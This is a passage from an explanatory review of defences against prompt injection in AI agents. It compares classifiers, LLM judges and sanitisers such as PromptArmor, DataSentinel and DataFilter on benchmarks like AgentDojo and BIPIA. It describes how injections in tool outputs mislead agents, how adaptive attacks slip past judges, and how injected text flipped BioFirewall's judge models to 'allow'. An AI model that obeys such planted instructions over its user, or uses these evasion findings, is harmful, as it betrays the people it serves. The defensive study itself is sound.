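Liu compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67 for false-positive rates but only 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, the correlation for detection was 0.01. Prismor and Sheltron, for instance, almost swapped places between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Testing a classifier on one agent benchmark therefore gives a fair idea of how often it will interrupt harmless work elsewhere, but a poor idea of how many attacks it will catch.

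We can also use the share of blocked tasks to check whether errors are independent. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs, and there are about 3.5 outputs per task. If its errors were independent, it would have blocked roughly 70% of tasks. It blocked fewer, as one would expect if false alarms cluster and some tasks have more outputs than others.

Liu counted 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo test, but these appear to be the same 195 outputs repeated for each of three attacks. If so, the 1% threshold depends on one or two unusual outputs, and small differences in detection rate between the top classifiers may mean little. PIGuard's low detection rate is still reliable, since its 95% interval runs only from 0.0% to 4.4%. Liu also ran a larger AgentDojo test with five other attacks. Horizon-Labs again had the highest detection rate, at 87.9%, and PIGuard detected 7.9%.

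The two kinds of column also come from different settings. Horizon-Labs blocked no AgentDojo tasks at its default threshold, which probably flags less text than the one Liu used to measure detection. An operator who keeps the default may catch somewhat less than 82.2%.

### What the classifiers had trained on

Two developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check it. Liu searched both sets for text from the benchmarks.

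PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, including emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu's main test used only the test half, none of which appears in PIGuard's data. But the two halves share a style and are in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard had been trained on very similar material. Earlier, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* had used BIPIA's emails and tables to conclude that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Another weakness of that comparison is that all the attacks were in emails or tables, while the harmless examples were chatbot prompts. A classifier could therefore have done well partly by distinguishing documents from prompts.

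PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it inside a product record.

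Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu checked the five public datasets that supplied these injections and found none of the benchmarks' attacks in them. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose *form* resembles its training data, regardless of the particular attacks' content.

The evidence for this is good but rests on only two audits. The searches could detect only exact copies, so they may have missed paraphrased attacks. And Prompt Guard 2 did well on both agent benchmarks, although its model card does not mention training on agent data. Meta credits a new training penalty that stops the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely.

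*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) checks for a related problem by leaving a whole dataset out of training and then testing on it. Of its 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by learning which dataset a text comes from, which doesn't help it classify new material.

Prompt Guard 2's results depend heavily on the test. The larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private test of direct attacks by users. It caught 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% on Liu's three tests, and 36.9% of a varied set of attacks when Shire and Kim ran it at its default threshold. Part of the gap must come from Meta's narrow definition of an attack, since many of the missed texts do not openly try to override anything.

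The kind of attack matters for the others too. BIPIA includes injections that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless chore. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the other methods Liu tested, including two LLM judges, caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that try to change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of injections that try to plant harmful code. On the kettle page, a classifier could catch a demand to send an email but miss an instruction to make the summary more flattering.

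### Markup and field names

The password confirmation that PIGuard flagged contains no instruction, so something about its form must have raised the score. Liu tested this by changing the form while keeping the content the same.

Software projects usually have a README file, which introduces the project and often contains many HTML tables, badges and links. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README passages in Liu's sample, and 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. For ProtectAI v2, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

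AgentDojo's tools return records in YAML, which puts a field name such as "message" or "date" before each value. Removing the field names reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate at the default threshold.

Sheltron lets the software label a text with its source. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A developer who overlooked this setting would probably have judged the classifier useless.

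These changes add almost no overhead, but they don't fix a classifier that can't separate attacks from harmless outputs. With field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

Stripping also creates a risk if the classifier reads a cleaned copy while the agent reads the original. An HTML comment removed during cleaning would then reach the agent unchecked. It is safest to give both the same text. Field names are a simpler case, because the developer's software normally writes them and an attacker can change only the values.

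Because format affects the scores, a gate can also fail when nobody is attacking it. If a shop's database starts returning JSON instead of plain text, the classifier may flag half the records, or its scores may fall and it may start missing attacks without anyone noticing.

### Format changes in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim tested format more directly in September 2026. They trained three classifiers and ran four existing models, including ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2.

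Their harmless texts are deliberately difficult. The main set has 1,472 prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models but contain no attacks. They took 872 from public collections of chatbot prompts and similar text, and wrote the other 600 themselves. Their best classifier, a version of DeBERTa, wrongly flagged 38% of the whole set.

A list of forbidden phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts.

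Shire and Kim then reformatted 333 of the difficult harmless prompts, each in three ways. The DeBERTa classifier flagged most of the reformatted prompts.

| Change | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrapping the prompt in JSON, as if a tool had returned it | 71.9% |
| Padding it with other text, as in a long retrieved document | 79.6% |
| Adding an official-looking prefix, like a system prompt's | 91.8% |

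The last figure is the least surprising, because a prefix that imitates a system prompt makes a harmless text look more like an attack to people too, and nobody independently checked that every altered text was still clearly harmless. The JSON wrapping result is more worrying, because wrapping adds no claim of authority and many real tools return JSON.

The existing models also had trouble. Across the three changes together, ProtectAI v2 flagged 45% of the texts, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33%, and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. These texts were hard to begin with, so the rates don't predict how often a classifier would flag an ordinary weather report in JSON.

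### No threshold was good enough

An operator who gets too many false alarms would usually raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 for their three classifiers, and trained each classifier five times in case one run was unlucky. They looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the difficult harmless prompts from public collections.

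No classifier in any run had a setting that met the 10% false-positive target while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. With F1 in that range, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based classifier and 27.7% for a third model. Even a 10% rate would be far too high for most products.

In the run that Shire and Kim examined, DeBERTa gave 63% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more, with little in between. Adjusting the threshold works well when the mistakes lie near the borderline. Here the classifier made its mistakes with high confidence, so only an extreme threshold would have let the misclassified prompts through.

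Adding harmless training examples reduced false positives substantially only on prompts similar to those examples. Shire and Kim added 419 examples in the style of the prompts they had written. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on those prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on prompts from public collections it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Using more of the added examples made no clear difference. These results fit Liu's finding that classifiers do best on text that resembles their training data. They also suggest that a developer who uses invented examples to reduce false positives should test the classifier on real ones.

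The threshold result applies to three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained on one collection of data, so other classifiers may not have this problem. Shire and Kim did not test Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender. A customer-service agent may see very few texts about prompt injection, while a programmer's assistant may see them every day.

### Fixed attacks and simulated tools

Liu and Shire and Kim used fixed attacks that nobody rewrote after seeing a classifier's verdict. An attacker who adapted to the classifier would get more attacks through, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates on harmless text do not depend on the attacker.

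The tools in AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulations that return fairly tidy records. Real tools also return long documents, messy web pages and half-broken data. Format alone can change a false-positive rate several times over, so a classifier that blocked 2% of tasks in a simulation may block many more in a real product. Liu also chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and planting them elsewhere, such as in a customer review, might have favoured different classifiers. The study left out commercial services that run only on their owners' servers.

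PIDS-Bench has narrower inputs, all of them single prompts in English. A program made the format changes, so nobody knows how common the reformatted texts are in real traffic.

A developer can repeat the part of Liu's method that uses harmless text with little work, by recording what the agent's own tools return during ordinary tasks, running a classifier over the outputs and counting the tasks it would have stopped. A real mailbox, unlike a simulated one, might already contain injections, but if they are as rare there as on the open web, they will hardly affect the count. Measuring detection takes more work, because the developer also has to plant attacks in realistic places and keep them out of the classifier's training data.

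## A general-purpose model as the judge

The small classifiers did best on text that resembled their training data, and nearly all of them took only the screened text as input. An LLM judge needs no training on injections and can take the user's request into account. But it is slower, and its verdict depends heavily on how the developer words its prompt.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function of two inputs: the samples it evaluates and a context that holds the instructions, the criteria and any examples. The judge can output a score, a label or a written explanation.

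Liu ran two simple judges alongside the fifteen classifiers. They work like this:

1. The software tells the model that it audits data returned by an assistant's tools. The model should answer "Yes" if the data tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. It should answer "No" if the data only describes a procedure or contains ordinary requests between people.
2. The software adds the user's request, the name of the tool and the first 6,000 characters of the tool's output.
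3. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply.
4. It computes the score as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.54, the score is 0.10. The operator then sets a threshold, as with a classifier.

The user's request matters because the same sentence can be harmless in one task and an injection in another. A line asking the assistant to email an order number to a supplier is fine if the user told the assistant to deal with the supplier's messages, but it is suspicious on the kettle page, where the user wanted a summary.

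Like the classifiers that read only the beginning of a text, these judges would miss the end of a long page unless the software split it.

Many hosted models don't return the probabilities. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, note that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no setting for them and that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them. The developer then gets only a yes or no. With no threshold to adjust, the developer can trade missed attacks against false alarms only by rewriting the question.

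A judge can also write out its reasoning before answering, but the reply may be cut off before it reaches a verdict. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested this approach with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and this happened on every adversarial input. A gate built on that judge would have let all of those inputs through or blocked them all, depending on whether the developer had set it to fail open or fail closed.

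### PromptArmor

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptArmor* that earlier attempts to detect injections by asking an off-the-shelf model used weak models and careless prompts. Researchers had long assumed that this approach would not work.

PromptArmor uses an ordinary model to check whether a text contains an injected prompt and, if so, to copy out the injected part. The software finds that passage in the original, deletes it and gives the rest to the agent. Because the model's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

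Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 running the agent. They combined user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases and tried four standard attack templates on each. They counted the attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four worked. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Gate | Harmless outputs flagged | Injected outputs missed | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
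|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5 | 64.3 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 51.4 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 68.7 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 76.4 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 |

GPT-4.1 followed the injected instructions in more than half of the attacks when acting as the agent, but detected almost all of the attacks when asked to look for them. Recognising an injection seems to be much easier for a model than ignoring one in the middle of a task.

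A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on its size. Shi and colleagues tested three models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of harmless outputs. When it reasoned first, it instead missed 75.7% of injected outputs. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.6% of injected outputs without reasoning and 15.8% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors either way.

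GPT-4.1 could have done well because it had seen AgentDojo in training. To test this, the model was given the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts, and its continuations were compared with the real ones. Only 3.5% were close matches, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

A better reason for caution is that AgentDojo's attacks are fairly blunt. Liu describes them as explicit instructions addressed to the model, which a capable model should spot easily. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested PromptArmor on newly generated cases, in which 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 7.5% with PromptArmor. A DeBERTa classifier also cut the rate to 7.5%, but the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks, against 90% with PromptArmor. On this evidence, PromptArmor's advantage over the classifier is that it disrupts harmless tasks less often. The published rates are all multiples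 of 2.5%, which suggests about forty cases, so PromptArmor may have reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to three.

Shi and colleagues also used a program that rewrites attack templates according to how well they work. The five best templates it found against PromptArmor succeeded 0.3% of the time. But these templates were weaker even against undefended agents, where they succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for templates developed without PromptArmor. A more capable attacker might find wording that gets past the judge and still works well against the agent.

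### DataSentinel and the secret key

A model can also detect injections without being asked about them, through a method researchers call *known-answer detection*. The software generates a random key, tells the model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text. The text counts as clean if the reply contains the key; otherwise, something in the text probably distracted the model from its task.

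An ordinary model is not an ideal detector of this kind, because it sometimes resists an injection that would hijack the agent, and repeats the key anyway. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detecting model to be *easier* to hijack. (This is Yupei Liu, not the Liu who tested the fifteen classifiers.)

Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated attacker searches for text that the agent's model follows but that still lets the detecting model repeat the key. The trainer then adjusts the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key on those texts but repeats it on clean ones. This is a *minimax* problem, in which the trainer minimises the worst result that the attacker can produce.

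DataSentinel's own tests used 35,700 contaminated texts based on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. The detector flagged almost no clean texts and missed at most 7% of any group of attacks. The same method with an untrained model missed up to 21% and flagged up to 10% of clean texts.

DataSentinel did much worse on agents' tool outputs. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, it missed 48.8% of injected outputs, though it flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. Its training tasks look little like tool outputs, so this may be another case of a detector working best on familiar kinds of text, but Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

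The method also needs the injection to contain an instruction that competes with the key. If the forty-first review only invents a safety award for the kettle, it contains no instruction to follow, so the detecting model repeats the key. DataSentinel's results were weaker when the attacker and the user wanted the model to perform the same task, because the attack can then succeed with misleading data alone.

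### Two judges on agents' tool outputs

Liu used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as judges, both small enough to run locally. The table compares the share of injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate by these judges and by Horizon-Labs, the best classifier on both agent benchmarks.

| | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
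| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

On each agent benchmark, both judges beat at least nine of the fifteen classifiers, a respectable result for models with no special training. The Llama figure for AgentDojo is very uncertain (95% interval 26.6% to 75.2%) because a few harmless outputs with high scores largely determine the threshold.

With the threshold at 0.5, the judges caught more attacks in AgentDojo (77.5% for Qwen and 87.0% for Llama) but also flagged 6.7% and 11.8% of the harmless outputs. On τ-bench, each would have stopped about 9% or 10% of harmless tasks. These smaller judges did not match PromptArmor's near-perfect results with larger models on AgentDojo.

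On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of two groups of attacks involving code, but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by reversing the text of the reply. Liu asked the judge about actions or tasks that the user had not requested. A reversed answer still answers the user's question, so a judge could reasonably say "No". Liu did not try other prompts and can't say how much of the gap comes from the wording.

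Giving a small classifier the user's request did not help. Liu passed the request to Sheltron, the only one of the fifteen that could accept it. Detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't mention this use, and the model may not have been trained on such input.

### Missing attacks with full confidence

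A judge's score is useful only if the operator knows what it means. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined the scores that detectors give to the attacks they miss. The study covered Protect AI's classifier, both Prompt Guard 2 models and a Qwen2.5-7B judge that was given only the text.

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts typed by users, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of text. This mimics the common practice of tuning a detector on a public benchmark and deploying it on different text.

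| Type of attack | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed directly by a user | 31.2% | 1.0% | 0.960 |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 46.7% | 0.1% | 0.929 |
| Behaviour changes planted in documents | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) | 8.1% | 8.8% | 0.961 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

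The behaviour changes included making the assistant reply in a cipher, in emoji or in another language. They resemble the group that Liu's Qwen judge almost entirely missed, and come from the same benchmark. But Biswas asked the judge directly about prompt injection, so the weakness isn't limited to the wording of Liu's prompt.

Biswas calls the judge the strongest detector overall. Prompt Guard 2's larger model and Protect AI's classifier each missed 69.3% of the behaviour changes, fewer than the judge did, but they flagged 14.5% and 39.7% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset their thresholds to flag only 1% of those documents, they missed 96.0% and 99.3% of the behaviour changes.

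To measure the confidence of the misses, Biswas defines *severity* as

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks,

where p is the detector's score. If three attacks get through with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the severity is 0.98. The judge's severity was 1.000 for every type of attack.

A severity of 1.000 sounds worse than it is, because a low threshold guarantees a high severity. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold t, so severity S must be greater than 1 − t. The three classifiers had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, which guaranteed a severity above 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks generally scored well below the threshold, but severity still adds less information here than the figure suggests.

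*Calibration* is how closely a detector's scores match the actual frequency of attacks. If a detector is well calibrated, about 10% of the texts it scores 0.1 are attacks. The usual way to measure calibration error is to group texts by score, compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

That average can hide missed attacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are attacks and a detector gives every text a score of 0. The average score is 0 and the share of attacks is 0.01, so the calibration error is only 0.01, even though the detector missed every attack. Biswas therefore also calculates the error on attacks alone, which is 1 in this example. On planted scams and misinformation, Prompt Guard 2's larger model had an ordinary error of 0.062 and an attack-only error of 0.907.

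Biswas blames the judge's misses on the fixed threshold, since an AUROC of 0.909 shows that the judge tended to score attacks above harmless texts. A threshold set on documents would probably catch more attacks, but perhaps not enough, because AUROC also counts performance at false-positive rates that no operator would accept. In Liu's AgentDojo test, the Qwen judge had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 57.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

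*From Detection to Decision* (2026) found the same gap. An LLM judge had the best AUROC of the methods tested, but at a 1% false-positive rate the methods caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Most of those attacks came from BIPIA, where Liu's judges also did badly.

If a person reviews only the texts the judge is uncertain about, they won't catch an attack that the judge scores as certainly harmless. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring texts as well would at least help the operator estimate how many attacks are getting through.

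### How the question changes the verdict

*When Benchmarks Lie* measured the effect of the prompt directly. It gave the same Llama-3.1-8B judge four different prompts on 10,054 texts.

| Prompt | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
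| Model told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security analyst prompt flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, which undercuts its otherwise impressive results. Naming the threat, by contrast, improved both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Even the prompt with examples did worse than a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. That classifier caught 68.2% of the injections and flagged 3.4% of the harmless texts.

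Shi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with GPT-3.5, which did not recognize the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition cut its miss rate from 60.2% to 15.7% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. They report that newer models did equally well with different prompts, so the prompt's wording may matter less for a stronger judge on an easy benchmark.

A prompt that works for one model can fail with another. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) adjusted their prompts on Google's Gemma 3 and used them unchanged on Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Asked directly whether a text was an attack, Gemma caught 95.7% of attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, while Llama caught 59.8% and Phi-4-mini 17.4%. Gemma also wrongly flagged 41.5% of the harmless sentences in NotInject.

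They then tried a mock trial, in which one copy of the model argued that the text was an injection, another argued that it was harmless, and a third gave the verdict. Gemma's false alarms on NotInject fell to 26.4%, but it caught only 73.8% of the attacks. Llama's detection rate fell sharply to 14.9%, while Phi's rose slightly to 25.6%. Adding the argument that the text was harmless seems to have made the judges more lenient overall, rather than better at telling attacks from harmless text.

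Newer models aren't always better judges. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.2 on the same prompt. GPT-5.2 caught more attacks but raised many more false alarms, and GPT-4o balanced detection and false alarms better. A developer who upgrades the model behind a judge should test the whole screening system again.

### Guarantees for a judge's prompt

Jawad and colleagues treat the choice of the judge's prompt as an optimisation problem. The developer sets α, the maximum share of attacks that the judge may miss, then searches for the prompt that lets through as many harmless texts as possible within that limit.

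A low miss rate in a test may be due to luck. If a prompt misses none of 100 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 90% confidence. Testing many prompts and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. If a developer tests 20 prompts and wants 90% confidence that all 20 upper limits hold, the standard correction raises the limit for a prompt with no misses to 5.2%.

Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures:

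- **CPS** writes 20 candidate prompts using one set of examples and tests them on another. It keeps the prompts whose upper limit is below α and picks the one that passes the most harmless texts.
- **CRISP** keeps rewriting prompts in response to the results. Repeated use of the same test attacks would gradually fit the prompts to them, so a statistical filter limits how much the search can learn from each test. When that allowance runs out, the search stops.

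The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability (90% in the experiments), the selected prompt's true miss rate is no higher than α. In the injection tests, every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new data. CPS could not certify any prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP certified one in all 12.

The price is a large number of false alarms. The table shows CRISP's results on BIPIA with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

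| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without optimisation | 38% | 7% |
| CRISP, α = 30% | 18% | 11% |
| CRISP, α = 20% | 14% | 15% |
| CRISP, α = 10% | 1% | 22% |

The guarantee covers missed attacks but puts no ceiling on false alarms. Few products could tolerate a gate that blocks 22% of harmless texts.

It also assumes that future texts come from the same distribution as the test examples and are drawn independently. For the kettle page, next month's injected reviews would have to be the same mixture as the ones the developer collected. Attackers can break this assumption because they choose what they write. Jawad and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt, and that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can void it.

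In a separate experiment, an attacker could submit up to 100 variations of each attack, and the attack counted as missed if the judge passed any of them. The strictest CRISP prompt missed at most 7% of attacks. A prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser that aims only for good average performance, missed 80% by the fortieth attempt. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method of attack.

The procedures also assume that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that identical inputs could get different verdicts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A hosted judge therefore doesn't strictly meet the assumption, though the effect on the paper's results was minor.

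### Judges and fixed rules

A judge has to read the hostile text to assess it, so the text can mislead the judge as well as the agent.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) compared judges to fixed rules in biosecurity. The BioFirewall software checks plans for editing the human genome before anyone carries them out. Each plan has structured fields, such as the type of edit and its location, and may include free text. The software removes the free text, applies its rules to the fields, and allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it.

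The researchers took plans that two open models, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-next-80b, had refused or flagged, and injected text into them using two methods. Each model changed its verdict to "allow" in three of six trials with one method and five of six with the other. Rewording the plan without an injection changed no verdicts. BioFirewall's verdict stayed the same in every trial because its rules don't take the text as input.

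With only 24 trials, the rates are rough, and other judges may be harder to mislead.

Fixed rules can't detect anything outside the fields they check. BioFirewall, for example, does not protect the step in which another program turns the researcher's request into a structured plan. If an injection misleads that program, or an adapter fills in a field wrongly, BioFirewall will apply its rules correctly to the wrong plan. Ali and colleagues exclude these cases from their claims and describe the result as a property of the screening step, not proof that the whole system is secure. The GitHub username lists have a similar limit when Maya quotes Oskar, but a judge that reads the quotation might detect the problem.

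BioFirewall also shows how much a statistical guarantee can depend on whether the test cases are independent. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts an upper limit of 1.03% on its rate of wrong refusals if the plans are independent. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them came from the same one, with only the gene's name changed. If each template counts as one independent case, the limit rises to 63.2%. A developer who certifies a judge on hundreds of variations of a few attacks would face the same problem.

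### Cost and delay

Judges are still much slower than classifiers, though some are faster than the one Li and Liu timed in 2024. Wu and Maslowski cite about 0.02 seconds per text for one small classifier and up to several seconds for a language model running on a local computer. In *Send a SCOUT First*, a GPT-4o judge took 1.46 seconds per request. At that speed, an agent that reads ten tool outputs one after another would wait almost 15 seconds for verdicts, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the classifier.

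The judge's design also affects how much computation screening takes. Liu's judges produce a single word, and DataSentinel's model only has to repeat a short key. PromptArmor's model must also copy out any injection it finds, while the mock trial runs a model three times for every text.

Using the judge only where it is likely to help saves time. SCOUT predicts which detector suits each text before running one, which cut the average delay to 0.88 seconds. A lighter model can also save time. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* found that two of Google's fast Gemini models were accurate and quick enough for live use. Many combinations of judges did worse than their best member.

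Wu and Maslowski suggest running the judge at the same time as the main model, which avoids most of the delay. This is safe only while the main model cannot change anything. An agent that can send email, for example, has to wait for the verdict before it acts on what it has read.

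## Cutting out the injected passage and keeping the rest

A hotel's web page gives its prices, its address and fifty guest reviews, one of which contains an injection. If a classifier or judge flags the page and the software drops it, the agent loses the prices, the address and the other 49 reviews. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao et al., 2025) calls this a denial of service, because the user's task fails even though the filter caught the attack. A rival hotel could cause this deliberately by posting a review with an injection so crude that every detector flags the page.

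Dropping only the hostile review works if the software can detect where each review begins and ends. Plain text often doesn't mark these boundaries, and an email or a report has no such divisions. Several sanitisers therefore try to remove just the injected words. Stripping hidden markup, as Claude Code Action does, is easy because a rule can find the text by its location. Removing visible injected sentences requires judging what they say.

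PromptArmor has a model copy out the injection, then deletes it from the original. Rennervate, by Zhong and colleagues, uses the attention inside the agent's own model to find and remove the tokens that the model seems to be treating as an injected instruction. Rennervate therefore needs access to the model's internals, which hosted models don't provide. DataFilter uses a separate model to reproduce the text without the injection.

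### How DataFilter works

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built from Llama-3.1-8B. It takes the user's instruction and the untrusted data, and returns the cleaned data. The agent's model then receives the original instruction with the cleaned data, so the filter can protect any model, including a hosted one.

The training examples come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. About 19,000 of its entries pair an instruction with some data. The researchers made four training examples from each:

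1. One keeps the data clean, and the correct output is the same data unchanged.
2. The other three contain a simulated injection, which is simply the instruction and data of another entry, presented in three different styles. The correct output is the data without it.
3. The injection goes at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and at a random point in the rest.
4. In 35% of the injected examples, the researchers first cut off some or all of the honest data.

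The last step fixes a fault in early versions of the filter, which sometimes deleted an injection and then added an ending that was not in the original text. Training on data that breaks off abruptly teaches the filter to stop where the data stops.

Tools often return JSON, and a model that rewrites a whole JSON record can break its syntax. The software therefore filters each field name and value separately, then rebuilds the record. This requires it to recognise the format, so records could break again if a tool switches to an unfamiliar format.

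Wang and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-4o as the agent's model. SEP in the table is a further set of injection tests.

| Measure | No filter | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo, posing as an important message | 42.2% | 0.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo, plain instruction | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, InjecAgent, plain instruction | 34.4% | 2.0% |
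| Attacks that succeeded, SEP, plain instruction | 14.1% | 3.4% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, "important message" attack | 46.7% | 72.5% |

The last row is the best argument for cutting. The filter let the model complete many tasks that the attack would have made it fail, which a gate that blocks the whole text cannot do. It added an estimated half a second to a task that took GPT-4o three seconds.

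### A weaker result from outside

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested DataFilter on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. They wrote each injection to suit the text around it. Some injections were instructions to put a phishing link or an advertisement in the answer, and others were instructions to pretend that the service was down. A small model, Qwen3-4B, did the tasks.

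| Average over 13 sets | No filter | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, no attack | 74% | 63% |
| Success of a standard attack template | 72% | 22% |
| Success of a plain instruction | 56% | 37% |

DataFilter helped, but attacks got through far more often than in its developers' tests. An advertisement for a computer shop in an article about computers is probably harder to spot than an instruction taken from an unrelated example.

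The loss in task score came mostly from long texts and code. On questions about short passages, the score fell only from 100% to 99%. When the model had to find the passage that matched a summary, the score fell from 100% to 34% with no attack, and in code completion it fell from 61% to 21%. DataFilter has to reproduce everything it keeps, and its training examples were mostly short, so it may be losing or garbling parts of long inputs. Geng and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

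Planted false facts mostly get past the filter because they contain no instruction to remove. In one test, false statements misled the model in 81% of cases without a filter and 78% with DataFilter.

### When the text is supposed to contain instructions

Most injections are commands, but manuals also consist mostly of commands. Wang and colleagues trained an early version of the filter without showing it the user's request. It stopped every AgentDojo attack, but only by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless sentences. Harmless text in AgentDojo can resemble instructions because it includes items such as an email containing a to-do list for the week.

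The user's request helps because the filter can use it to work out what the text is for. If the user wants a summary of a coffee machine's manual, the step about descaling belongs there. But a planted step that sends the reader to a fake registration site also seems to belong.

Wang and colleagues give an example of each error. In the first, a user asked for the ingredients of chocolate chip cookies for a shopping list, and the filter deleted cooking steps from a carbonara recipe in the same file. This did no harm, because the user needed only the cookie ingredients. In the second, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the file contained an instruction to transfer $30,000 to an attacker. The filter left it in because bills normally contain payment instructions.

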